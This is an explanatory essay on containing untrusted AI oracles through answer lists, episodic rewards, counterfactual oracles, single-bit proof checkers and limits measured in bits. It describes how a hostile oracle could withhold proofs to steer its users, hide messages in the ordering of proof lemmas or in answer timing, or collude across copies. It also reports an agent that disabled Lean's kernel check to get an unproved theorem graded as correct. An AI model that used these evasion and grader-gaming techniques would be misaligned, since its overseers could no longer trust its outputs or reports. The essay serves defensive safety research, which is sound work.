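If every answer on the list is safe, users can benefit even from an oracle they distrust. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, give the example of a prize behind one of N doors. The oracle knows where the prize is, and is friendly with probability p. A player who opens the door it names wins with probability p. A hostile oracle always names an empty door, so any other door wins with probability (1 − p) / (N − 1). Following the advice is better whenever p is greater than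 1/N. With 20 doors, it makes sense to follow an oracle that is 90 per cent likely to be hostile. This changes if one door hides a bomb, because a hostile oracle would name that door.

Items that look harmless on their own can combine into a dangerous answer. One entry in Armstrong's contest would let an oracle choose up to seven chemical elements and compounds from a list and state their proportions. The users would try to make a patentable material from them, and the oracle's score would rise with the price of the patent rights at auction. Another participant pointed out that the oracle could invent something obviously very dangerous and set off a bidding war between governments. Even if most of the listed substances were ordinary, the oracle's answers were recipes, and there were too many possible recipes for anyone to check them all.

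An item's safety can also depend on who reads it. Wei Dai, who submitted many of the contest entries, suggested asking an oracle to name the location and type of the most serious bug in a program. Experts would then search there, and the oracle's reward would depend on how serious a bug they found. Wei Dai noted that the answer could be used for attack as well as defence.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, using games between an attacker and a defender. In one game, both players search for a treasure in one of two places, and they split it if they both choose the right one. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each still gets half, so the advice achieves nothing. In other games, the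 researchers found that an AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. People who write answer lists could use this result, since a list determines how much an answer can reveal.

Other AI systems can make a list unsafe too. Wei Dai also proposed letting an oracle choose from a list of possible actions and rewarding it according to the consequences of its choice. Another participant imagined a case where a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would recommend one of the other actions. The people who wrote the list don't know about the hostile AI, so each action might look reasonable to them.

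### Rewards that end with the question

The design also requires the reward to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current question and is settled before the next one. Otherwise, an oracle might give up some reward now to gain influence over later questions.

Miller and colleagues propose training two kinds of chess oracle, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player doesn't know which kind is giving the advice. A position has a limited number of legal moves, so an oracle that suggests one move at a time is choosing from a list. But the hostile oracle is trained to make the player lose the game, so the researchers expect it to suggest some strong moves to win the player's trust, and to steer the game towards positions where bad moves look good. They also suggest measuring how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before players do better by listening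 to it. A threshold of 40 per cent would be a worse result for the oracle approach than one of 20 per cent.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the two designs, a reader described an oracle that answers every question with the same message, which would lead to its release. Someone would eventually read the message, and the oracle would then get the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward would gain nothing, because each episode ends before anyone reads such a message. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward, so they can in theory make it episodic.

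This reply covers the reward that designers specify, but a trained system may pursue something else. During the contest, Paul Christiano objected to arguments of the form "manipulation doesn't increase the reward, so the model won't manipulate", and wanted arguments about which models training would find. Evan Hubinger, another participant, compared an oracle that cares only about its own reward with one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies. The two would be hard to distinguish by testing them on the training questions, although only the second has a reason to cooperate across episodes.

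Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to address this during training. They contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Their system learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective equally well. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers are small, but they haven't measured either for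 a real system.

### When the answer changes the outcome

Even a safe oracle may give an unhelpful answer if the answer affects what it predicts. Armstrong and his co-author illustrated this with a company whose investors react to a published profit forecast. The company's actual profit is 0.7 times what it would have been without the forecast, plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the profit would have been 6 without a forecast and the oracle predicts 6, the actual profit will be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A prediction of 10.5 comes true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls forecasts like 6 self-defeating and forecasts like 10.5 self-fulfilling.

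An oracle that chooses from a list doesn't have to get the number right, because only the order matters. Its answer will be useful if the question is "top answer preserving", meaning the answer doesn't change which item is best. If a forecast raised the profits of five companies by the same proportion, the most profitable company would stay the same. But naming one company may help only that company. Suppose naming a company has the same effect as publishing a self-fulfilling forecast, which multiplies that company's profit by 1.75 and leaves the other companies' profits unchanged.

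| Company | Undisturbed profit | Profit if named | Most profitable if named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10.5 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 8.75 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 5.25 | No |
| E | 2 | 3.5 | No |

The oracle earns the full reward for naming A, B or C, so it has no incentive to prefer the company that would have done best anyway. As long as every item on the list is safe, this makes the oracle less useful but no more dangerous. The effect can also work in the opposite direction. For instance, if investors rush to buy the stock that an oracle names, the best available choice may finish only in the top ten.

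Users can sometimes hide an oracle's answer until they have judged the result. One contest entry proposed asking an oracle to rank a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge they would produce. A program would choose three at random, and the users would carry them out and have experts rank them. Nobody would see the oracle's ranking until the experts had finished, so it couldn't influence them. The oracle would earn its reward only if the two rankings agreed.

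A different design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the effect of the answer by rewarding accuracy only when nobody reads it. A random process hides the answer with a small probability ε. If this happens, the users wait for the outcome and reward the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise they read the answer, and the reward is the same whatever it says. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which for the company is a profit of 6.

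The users must not ask the question again after an answer has been hidden, because a later answer could then affect the outcome. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that the probability of n hidden answers in a row is only εⁿ, and that users would probably become very frustrated. If ε is 1 per cent, an oracle asked three times would base its prediction on how people behave during a one-in-a-million run of hidden answers.

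Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer doesn't describe the world its readers are in. If someone reads the forecast of 6, the profit will be 7.8. Heitzig prefers forecasts that stay correct after people read them, but there may be several of these. For example, a start-up might have a 10 per cent chance of success if an oracle announces 10 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if it announces 90. An oracle that chooses between these forecasts affects the start-up's chance of success, and might learn to choose the forecast that favours the outcome it prefers.

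Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values according to a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose. For a single number, under fairly mild assumptions, the set is an interval. One end is the outcome if the oracle says nothing, and the other is the value that users would reach by repeatedly publishing a forecast and updating it to match the predicted result. For the company, this process gives 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report 6 to 10.5. Bengio and colleagues also take the choice away from the predictor by having a separate program select among self-fulfilling forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit.

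### Safe answers that combine badly

Users might try to get more information by asking several oracles, or the same one several times. Armstrong and his co-author considered a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. If a list of 1,024 is too long to check, the users could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, so that each oracle chooses from only 32 options.

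But the users still get one of 1,024 complete answers. If one of these would lead them to release the oracles, each oracle could supply half of it. Neither half would be harmful alone, so checking the two lists of 32 separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The oracles wouldn't need to communicate if each could work out what the other would say.

The proposed remedy is to divide the question into parts that the users can check one at a time. Suppose that a machine has 1,024 components in 32 modules, and one component is faulty. The first oracle names a module, and engineers test it to confirm that the fault is there. They ask the second oracle which of the module's 32 components is faulty only after this test. The first oracle receives its reward before the second one answers, so it would lose reward if it contributed half of a harmful message instead of naming the right module. If the engineers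 couldn't test the module without knowing the component, they would have to reward both oracles at the end, and the oracles could again gain by cooperating.

A single answer can have the same problem if it contains several items. The contest entry about experiments would eventually show users the oracle's top ten out of a million. Naming one experiment takes about 20 bits, but a set of ten can carry about 177 bits. Checking each experiment for safety wouldn't rule out a dangerous combination.

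The contest rules generally allowed only one oracle per problem, used once per episode, and anyone who wanted more had to justify it. Some participants proposed running several oracles on the same mathematical problem and releasing a proof only if all the oracles agreed. They reasoned that honest oracles would agree on the truth, while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. Another participant replied that dishonest oracles might also agree if one way of lying benefits them most.

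Counterfactual oracles can also be unsafe when several are used together. They don't need a list, so users can ask for long texts, such as the articles that researchers would write over the next year if the oracle's answer stayed hidden. One participant noticed that a hostile AI that emerged during that year could write some of the text that the oracle predicts. If other oracles had overlapping prediction periods, messages from much further in the future could pass back from one oracle to the next. The participant later accepted that users could prevent this by stopping the use of all oracles whenever one oracle's answer is hidden, until its prediction period ends. A message could still come from within a single period.

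### Who writes the list, and what use remains

The contest offered $1,000 in prizes and closed at the end of August 2019. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two entries shared the prize for the best low-bandwidth question. In William_S's entry, people who plan to build a safe AI system list possible criticisms of their plan, and the oracle chooses one. They spend a fixed time thinking about that criticism and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. Wei Dai's entry would ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime being committed or planned. Investigators would make a limited search of the place it chose, and search more intrusively only if they found enough evidence.

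Many of the other entries didn't list possible answers. Participants asked which question they should ask, which direction of safety research was best, or what "good" means, and sometimes allowed answers of up to 100 words. Armstrong replied that the users of a low-bandwidth oracle have to specify the possible answers and how they would check them. The oracle therefore can't offer new ideas. In William_S's proposal, for example, it can't point out a fatal flaw in the plan unless someone has already put that flaw on the list.

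Wei Dai's entries partly avoid this problem with answers that point to something, such as a place, a line of code or an old forum comment. Nobody has to write these answers one by one, and the oracle can draw attention to something that everyone has overlooked. But there are too many answers to check individually, since a list of places to search could include any of the roughly five trillion ten-metre squares on the Earth's surface. Users would have to rely on a general argument that the search is harmless wherever it takes place. That may be reasonable for a brief look at a warehouse, but less so for a military base.

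The need to score answers further limits which questions users can ask. They have to settle the reward by the end of the episode, which rules out questions such as why we have found no alien civilisations. Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to score. One participant wanted to ask whether to release an AI system that its developers believed was safe, but another replied that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer. People can also misjudge the result. A participant who proposed rewarding an oracle for researchers' progress admitted that this would favour apparent insight over real insight, and Armstrong agreed that the problem would remain until someone could measure the real kind.

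Low-bandwidth oracles therefore suit questions where people can list safe options, can't tell which is best, and will be able to judge the result fairly soon. Choosing which research to fund or which part of a program to inspect could meet these conditions. Miller and colleagues, who include Armstrong, called oracles in general only moderately promising and expected them to work for a short period at best, but thought them worth studying because the stakes are high and aligning AI is difficult.

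## Proof checkers that release a single bit

People who write an answer list have to judge whether each item is safe. In mathematics, they can avoid this because a simple program can check a proof without anyone reading it. The users choose a statement, an untrusted AI system writes a proof, and a checker tests the proof and then deletes it. The users learn only whether the checker accepted a proof. They never see the AI's text, so the AI can't use it to persuade them.

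This works because a formal proof is a list of steps, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The checker only has to compare each step with the rules. Sarma and Hay (2017) point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing therefore suits language models unusually well. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

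### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

One version of the design is named after the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. This version comes at the end of an imagined argument about how much one would have to restrict an oracle before trusting it.

A proponent starts with an AI system that only answers questions. A sceptic replies that its safety depends on the builders' ability to give it that goal and no other. The proponent moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but the currents in its circuits also give off radio waves. The proponent adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware or about people, but the AI might deduce a lot from its own code. The proponent then cuts the answers to a few bits, fixes when they are sent, and suggests asking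 which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The sceptic objects that an AI with the wrong goals could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI in the future.

Finally, the proponent suggests that the AI only prove theorems chosen in advance. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. The sceptic agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

The sceptic judges the system by whether it could help protect the world from other AI systems, and knowing that a conjecture is provable doesn't obviously do that. Some fields of mathematics might advance by decades. But the sceptic works on the mathematics of safe AI and expects that field to gain a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up theorems. Its researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it holds. The proponent offers to let the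 AI suggest theorems too, but this would give it a rich output channel again, which it could use to influence the design of future AI systems.

### What "proved" and silence mean

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. With a sound checker, the possible results are as follows.

| The statement | The AI submits a valid proof | The AI submits anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Has a proof | "Proved" | Silence |
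| Has no proof | Can't happen | Silence |

If the statement has no proof, the checker will reject everything the AI submits, however intelligent the AI is. The checker therefore can't output a false "proved". The AI has a choice only when a proof exists, and the choice is whether to reveal that one exists.

If the AI returns no valid proof, it may be that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. The users may also have made the proof harder to find by how they formalized the problem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains that a correct formal description of a program can still be very hard to prove anything about. For instance, provers often handle reasoning through a list well in one direction and badly in the other. Asking for a proof of the statement's negation helps only sometimes, because the axioms leave some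 statements neither provable nor refutable.

An AI that can withhold proofs can influence what its users do next. Suppose the users ask for a proof that design A is secure, and plan to try design B if they get no answer. An AI that prefers B can steer them to it by withholding the proof. The users could replace an AI they suspect of this, or compare several AI systems on problems of different difficulty, but they would need to know how hard each problem is. They could also commit in advance to a full plan of questions, including what to ask after each possible result. This would keep the AI from influencing the plan, but the users would have to foresee everything they will need. They can release every result at a fixed deadline to stop the AI from signaling through the timing of its answer.

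### From proofs to other checkable answers

The same design works for any question where a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a yes. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP and the evidence a certificate. If the question is whether a van can visit 50 warehouses in under 3,000 kilometres, the certificate is a route. The checker adds up the distances, reports "yes" and deletes the route.

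The users then know that a short enough route exists, but they don't have one. They might try to find one bit by bit, asking whether any valid route has a description that begins with 0, then 00, and so on. This is unsafe because if valid routes exist in both branches and the AI stays silent about the first, the users will move on to the second. By choosing when to stay silent, the AI can lead them to whichever valid route it prefers.

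To prevent this, the checker must be able to confirm a no as well as a yes. Interactive proofs, in which a prover (here, the AI) and a verifier exchange messages, make this possible for many problems. Suppose the question is whether two diagrams show different networks or the same network with its points renamed. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the AI which diagram it used. If the networks differ, a powerful enough AI can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which diagram was used, so the AI will be right half the time. Its chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

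The verifier's random choices are essential, because interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier can't handle any problems outside NP. With randomness, they can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in generalised versions of many board games belongs to this class. A verifier that uses randomness can reach a wrong answer, but this is extremely unlikely.

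The users can now ask for the route that comes first alphabetically among those with the shortest descriptions. Only one route fits, and the AI has to prove each yes-or-no answer. If the route's description is 1,000 bits long, the users need about 1,000 questions once they know the length. If the AI stops answering, they stop asking. The AI can withhold the route but can't substitute another.

This may not be practical. The standard result limits the memory that the prover needs, but the prover may take an enormous amount of time, so answering the verifier could be much harder than solving the original problem. Supporters hope to obtain software, hardware and perhaps molecular machines this way. Someone would first have to describe each one mathematically, and if the description omitted something, the resulting design could still be dangerous even though the AI had no freedom to choose it.

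### Hidden messages in valid proofs

Most users will want to see the proof, and releasing it opens a much wider channel. A participant in *Contest* assumed that a correct proof in a formal language couldn't contain a hidden message. Someone pointed out in reply that it is easy to hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas (intermediate results) and steps, and that people would struggle to tell which steps the proof needed.

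The checker doesn't limit how much information an AI can hide in a proof, because it accepts every valid proof. If a proof uses 20 lemmas that don't depend on one another, the AI can arrange them in 20! orders, which can encode 61 bits. Longer proofs can encode far more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If there were just two equally good ways to write each of these theorems, the choices could encode about 3,700 characters of text. Nobody is likely to read 13 million lines closely enough to notice. Another participant worried that outsiders might search published proofs for such messages and act on them.

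Participants in the contest suggested requiring the shortest proof, or the first one in some fixed order. If only one proof qualifies, the AI can't encode a message in its choice of proof. But the AI would have to prove that no shorter proof exists, and the number of candidates to rule out grows exponentially with length. For anything like the Fermat proof, this looks hopeless without a much better method than trying them all.

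A released program is riskier than a released proof, because people will run it. A checker might confirm that a program sorts every list correctly, but a program that does so might also send the lists to someone else. The formal statement has to rule out such extra behaviour explicitly.

### Settings that travel with the proof

The guarantee that "proved" is never false depends on everything that contributes to the verdict. Many AI-written proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each proof, so trusting Lean mainly means trusting the kernel.

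One of the *BenchShield* cases shows how a candidate can get around a proof checker. In a task from Terminal-Bench 3, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. According to Zheng and colleagues, the agent changed a debugging option in its submitted files so that the kernel's check would not run, then supplied something that did not prove the theorem. The grader, which was in a separate environment, applied the submitted changes, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave full marks.

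Isolation did block the agent's attempt to edit stored build files in the same run. Those files weren't part of the submission, so they never reached the grader. The debugging option did reach it, because it was in a file that the grader was supposed to accept. This candidate therefore faced a different grader than an honest candidate would have, so the selection was impure even though the agent never touched the grader's environment.

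Zheng and colleagues argue that rejecting any submission that mentions this option would fix only one symptom, since other settings might have similar effects. More generally, the grader should supply its own settings, its own copy of the theorem and its own list of permitted axioms, and take only the proof from the AI. An ordinary Lean file can contain commands and definitions as well as proofs, but a format that allows only proof steps excludes settings.

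A second failure involved a trusted component of the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an implausibly short proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean allows a proof to settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel but requires trusting the compiler too. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different results on the same input. The proof combined the two results into a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra axiom for the compiled calculation.

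Sarma and Hay described a similar risk in 2017. They treated theorem provers and computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas, as early oracles restricted to mathematics. Computer algebra systems make mistakes in special cases. One simplified a fraction before solving an equation and gave 1 as a solution, although the original expression was undefined at 1. If a theorem prover relies on such results, the combination may be less trustworthy than the prover alone, and a more capable AI system could exploit the flaws. Having the prover verify each simplification avoids this, but developers would have to rebuild software that took hundreds of person-years to write.

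Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. The two Lean cases are consistent with that, since neither defeated the kernel's logic. In the first, the kernel's check never ran, and in the second, the kernel accepted an axiom based on another program's work. Kleppmann's claim applies only to the kernel, but users also depend on the rest of the system.

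Deleting the proof makes such mistakes harder to find, because nobody can inspect it afterwards. Trail of Bits advises people who receive a proof from someone else to follow Lean's guidance on validating it, and wants more work on alternative kernels. A single-bit system would have to validate the proof automatically before deleting it, for example by releasing "proved" only if several independently written checkers agree and the proof uses no extra axioms.

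### Proofs about software that people already have

A single bit is more useful for some theorems than for others. Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 1995, so they would learn little from the word "proved" alone. For an open conjecture, the same word would settle the question without explaining the answer. If the theorem is about a program that people already use, they may not need to see the proof.

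Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a large project of this kind, carried out with its partner Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes, but cover only the inputs they try. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs under 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote proofs for the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, to check. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 places where a test calls into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

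The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts them at a billion. Users of the libraries could get most of the benefit from the 239 "proved" results alone. Anthropic is instead publishing many of the proofs and has invited others to verify them, which makes errors easier to find but doesn't stop a proof from containing a message.

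The single-bit design fits less well where Claude changed the code. OpenNET reports finding and patching hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could let data overflow its allotted memory. A patch is a new output that people will run, and there are usually many ways to write one. The proof shows that the patched program doesn't crash under the stated conditions, but it doesn't show that the patch does nothing else.

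The project weakens the sceptic's objection that proofs of chosen theorems are useless. People would like to prove many programs secure, and they already know roughly which theorems they want. Some of these proofs could make AI systems easier to contain. For example, SplitBench assumes that no candidate will exploit a fault in the operating system's kernel, and a proof about that kernel could support the assumption. This still falls well short of the sceptic's standard of a system that could protect the world from dangerous AI.

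### What a formal statement leaves out

A library can pass all of these proofs and still be wrong, because they show only that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, could meet that standard. This standard is a weak criterion for a good library, though a reasonable one for a common class of security flaws.

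The proofs also describe a model of a computer, in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux's behavior. A proof doesn't cover the same library compiled for a different processor, because that is a different program. An error in the description of Linux could also make a true theorem misleading about real machines.

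Such assumptions can be hard to find. The Ethereum Foundation compared the claims about a Lean verification of a system called SP1 with what its code assumed and proved. The announced result depended on the assumptions that Lean's kernel was correct, the translation of the official RISC-V description was accurate, memory behaved consistently, certain lookup tables were right, and the mechanism connecting separately verified parts worked. A fault in any of these could undermine the result even if every proof were valid.

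Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) similarly observes that people still decide which question is worth proving, and expresses doubt that they can hand this decision over to machines. For many aims, such as reducing accidents without harming workers in some other way, nobody knows how to write the formal statement. An AI could draft one, but people would then have to read and judge the draft, and the AI could influence them through what it chose to include.

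## What a limit in bits bounds and what it does not

An answer list and a proof checker both limit how many different messages an oracle can send. A channel of b bits allows 2ᵇ messages, and users can count these without understanding how the oracle works. But the number of possible messages doesn't directly measure the likelihood of harm, which is what users care about.

### The chance that a harmful option is available

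Suppose a company wants a new warehouse layout and has a test for screening candidates. The test doesn't detect every danger, so a share d of the layouts that pass would cause serious harm. A program draws a menu of M passing layouts at random, and an AI system chooses one. In the worst case, the AI is hostile, recognises every harmful layout and chooses one whenever it can. Even then, it can do harm only if the menu contains at least one harmful layout.

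The chance of this follows from the same arithmetic as the chance that a set of candidates contains a tamperer. For M independent draws, it is

1 − (1 − d)ᴹ, which is at most M × d.

The simpler limit, M × d, holds even if the draws aren't independent, because each draw adds at most d to the chance. The table shows the exact chance for three values of d.

| Choice allowed | Layouts on the menu | d = one in a million | d = 1% | d = 50% |
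|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.0002% | 2.0% | 75% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 0.0008% | 7.7% | 99.6% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.003% | 27.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a random layout has probability d of being harmful, each extra bit of choice roughly doubles the chance of a harmful layout while that chance is small. A company that accepts a risk r can allow about log₂(r / d) bits. If d is one in a million and the company accepts a risk of 0.1 per cent, it can allow about 10 bits. If d is 1 per cent, no limit on choice is strict enough, because even a single random layout exceeds the accepted risk.

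The formula already assumes that the AI never misses a harmful layout, so its result doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. This makes a limit in bits attractive for systems that may be far more capable than their users. The bits measure how much choice the AI has, regardless of the output's length. An AI that can only pick one of two random layouts has one bit of influence over their contents, even if each layout fills 50 pages.

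The bound assumes that the AI didn't shape the menu. If the AI writes two layouts and the company picks one, the choice takes only one bit, but both layouts may be harmful. An AI can also shape a menu indirectly, for example by supplying the program that makes the random draws or by advising earlier on what the test should check. When people write the list themselves, as they do for a low-bandwidth oracle, d is the chance that an item is harmful despite their checks. They can only estimate d, perhaps from how often they have made similar mistakes.

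### Choosing from a random subset

Random draws require a way to produce acceptable outputs without the AI. For hard problems nobody has one, which is why people would want an oracle. To get around this, Fischer (2024) proposes in *How to safely use an optimizer* that the oracle search for outputs while a random rule decides which ones it may return.

Fischer imagines an oracle that is very good at finding high-scoring outputs but may also pursue a goal of its own. S is the set of outputs that score well enough for the users, and D is the set of dangerous outputs within S. The users pick a random hash function, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and they accept only outputs with the number 0. Each output therefore has a 1 in m chance of getting the number 0. A program can check both the score and the hash number, so the users don't have to trust the oracle about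 either.

Suppose a trillion outputs are good enough, a million of these are dangerous, and m is a billion. On average, 1,000 good-enough outputs will qualify, but only 0.001 dangerous ones. The chance that any dangerous output qualifies is at most |D| / m, or 0.1 per cent. The chance that no good-enough output qualifies is less than m / |S|, which is also 0.1 per cent. The first bound is the menu bound again, because the menu has about M = |S| / m outputs and the dangerous share is d = |D| / |S|, so M × d = |D| / m.

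Fischer's proofs require only that the hash function spread outputs evenly over the m numbers and treat any two outputs independently. Simple families of functions do this, so the hash function doesn't have to be cryptographic.

The users want m to be far above |D| and far below |S|, but they don't know either number. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar, easier problems with known solutions. Fischer also expects a wide margin for error, because plans to take over the world are so hard to devise that they must be extremely rare. But each rewording of a plan has its own hash number and counts separately. If the oracle can phrase one dangerous plan in a billion ways, that plan adds a billion outputs to D. A format that leaves little freedom in wording would reduce this problem.

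At the extreme, the users could set m about equal to |S|, so that on average only one good-enough output qualifies. The oracle then has almost no choice, so its answer is close to a random draw from S. Fischer compares this to a quantilizer, a system that picks at random among its top-rated options, as the company could do with its safety managers' plans. But if the hash numbers behave like independent random draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the good-enough outputs qualifies. With an average of ten qualifying outputs, the chance falls to about 0.005 per cent, and the oracle still has only about 3.3 bits of choice.

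The users also need a policy for when the oracle returns nothing. They may decide that the rule was too strict and lower m, but a hostile oracle could keep withholding answers until a dangerous output qualifies. In the example, halving m ten times reduces it to about a million, which raises the expected number of qualifying dangerous outputs from 0.001 to about one. Comparing several oracles might expose this strategy, but Fischer notes that the comparison would fail if all sufficiently capable oracles adopted it. The users could also fix m in advance and give up if they get no answer.

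### Flaws that many plans share

Fischer's method works only if dangerous outputs are rare. The writer Gwern objected in a comment on Fischer's post that they are common, because security takes deliberate work and a plan that omits it will usually be insecure. In Gwern's example, users ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan involves rented servers, databases and several copies of the oracle. The users find nothing suspicious in it, but it doesn't mention changing the default database passwords. Outsiders find the databases within hours and copy the oracle from the backups, and soon thousands of people are using it without its safety training. The oracle didn't intend any of this, since it had no reason to consider passwords while working on cancer.

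Fischer agreed that the method suits only goals that most good-enough outputs would achieve safely, but still thought ruling out deliberate sabotage was extremely useful, because users would then have to guard against accidents and human attackers, not a superintelligent opponent. In the cancer example, they could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on other machines. Gwern replied that cautious people would also have advised against connecting language models to the internet, but people did it anyway. Fischer accepted that the method doesn't solve this wider coordination problem.

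Gwern also argued that when a flaw is common, even one bit of influence is dangerous. In Gwern's example, the oracle's plan might need a database, and both MongoDB and PostgreSQL are respectable choices. According to Gwern, MongoDB shipped with insecure defaults of a kind that PostgreSQL had fixed in the 1990s. If the oracle uses its one bit to choose MongoDB every time, the chance of a leak rises to nearly 100 per cent. Another commenter objected that Fischer's method doesn't give the oracle that choice, because when two outputs qualify, the oracle chooses between two complete plans, which may both use the same database. Fischer agreed, and said that measuring optimisation in bits is much subtler than it first appears.

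A simple calculation, which neither Gwern nor Fischer made, helps to test both positions. Suppose that half of the good-enough plans have the database flaw. An oracle with no choice of plan would then return a flawed one 50 per cent of the time. One bit lets it choose between two random plans, and at least one of them has the flaw 75 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 94 per cent with two bits (four plans) and 99.6 per cent with three (eight plans). One bit therefore leaves a substantial chance that the oracle has no flawed plan to choose, unless that bit directly decides which database to use.

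Adding a second random plan raises the chance of a flaw by d × (1 − d). The increase peaks at 25 percentage points when d is one half and is negligible when d is one in a million. So Gwern is right that a little influence can do a lot of damage when a flaw is common. A limit in bits is most useful against flaws that hardly ever arise by accident. Fischer's example is a backdoor that exploits an obscure compiler bug, which should be very rare among the valid ways to write a program. To deal with common flaws, the users have to improve the test. If they accept only plans that change the default passwords, the flawed plans are no longer in S, and the oracle can't choose them.

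### Counting every distinguishable answer

Users can underestimate how much information a channel carries if they count only the answers they asked for. In computer security, a covert channel is one that a system's designers didn't intend. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) distinguishes storage channels, which carry information in the content of a response, from timing channels, which carry it in the response's arrival time. An oracle that answers yes or no may be able to use both.

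If the oracle can say yes or no in any one of 60 seconds, or stay silent, it has 121 possible answers, and the channel carries about 6.9 bits instead of one. If the users release every answer at a fixed time, only yes, no and silence remain, which is about 1.6 bits. If they also replace silence with a no, the channel carries one bit. A sound proof checker allows even less, because it never releases a false "proved".

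The timing of an answer matters only if someone or something reacts to it. Even if users ignore when a yes arrives, a log file may record the time, and another AI system may read the log. It is therefore safer to count every difference that a person or system outside the sandbox could detect.

Designers can also obscure a covert signal by adding noise, but this can make a system much less useful. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an ordinary user can change an entry only if every user with a higher security clearance agrees. A spy among the cleared users could send the ordinary user one bit by agreeing or refusing. If the other cleared users occasionally refuse at random, a refusal becomes harder to interpret, but legitimate updates also fail more often. In an example with 15 cleared users, a legitimate update takes about five attempts on average if each user refuses 10 per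 cent of the time, and about 210 if each refuses 30 per cent of the time.

Repeated questions add bits. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different sequences of answers, or 59,049 (about 15.8 bits) if the users can also see when a question gets no answer. A thousand yes-or-no questions allow 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text.

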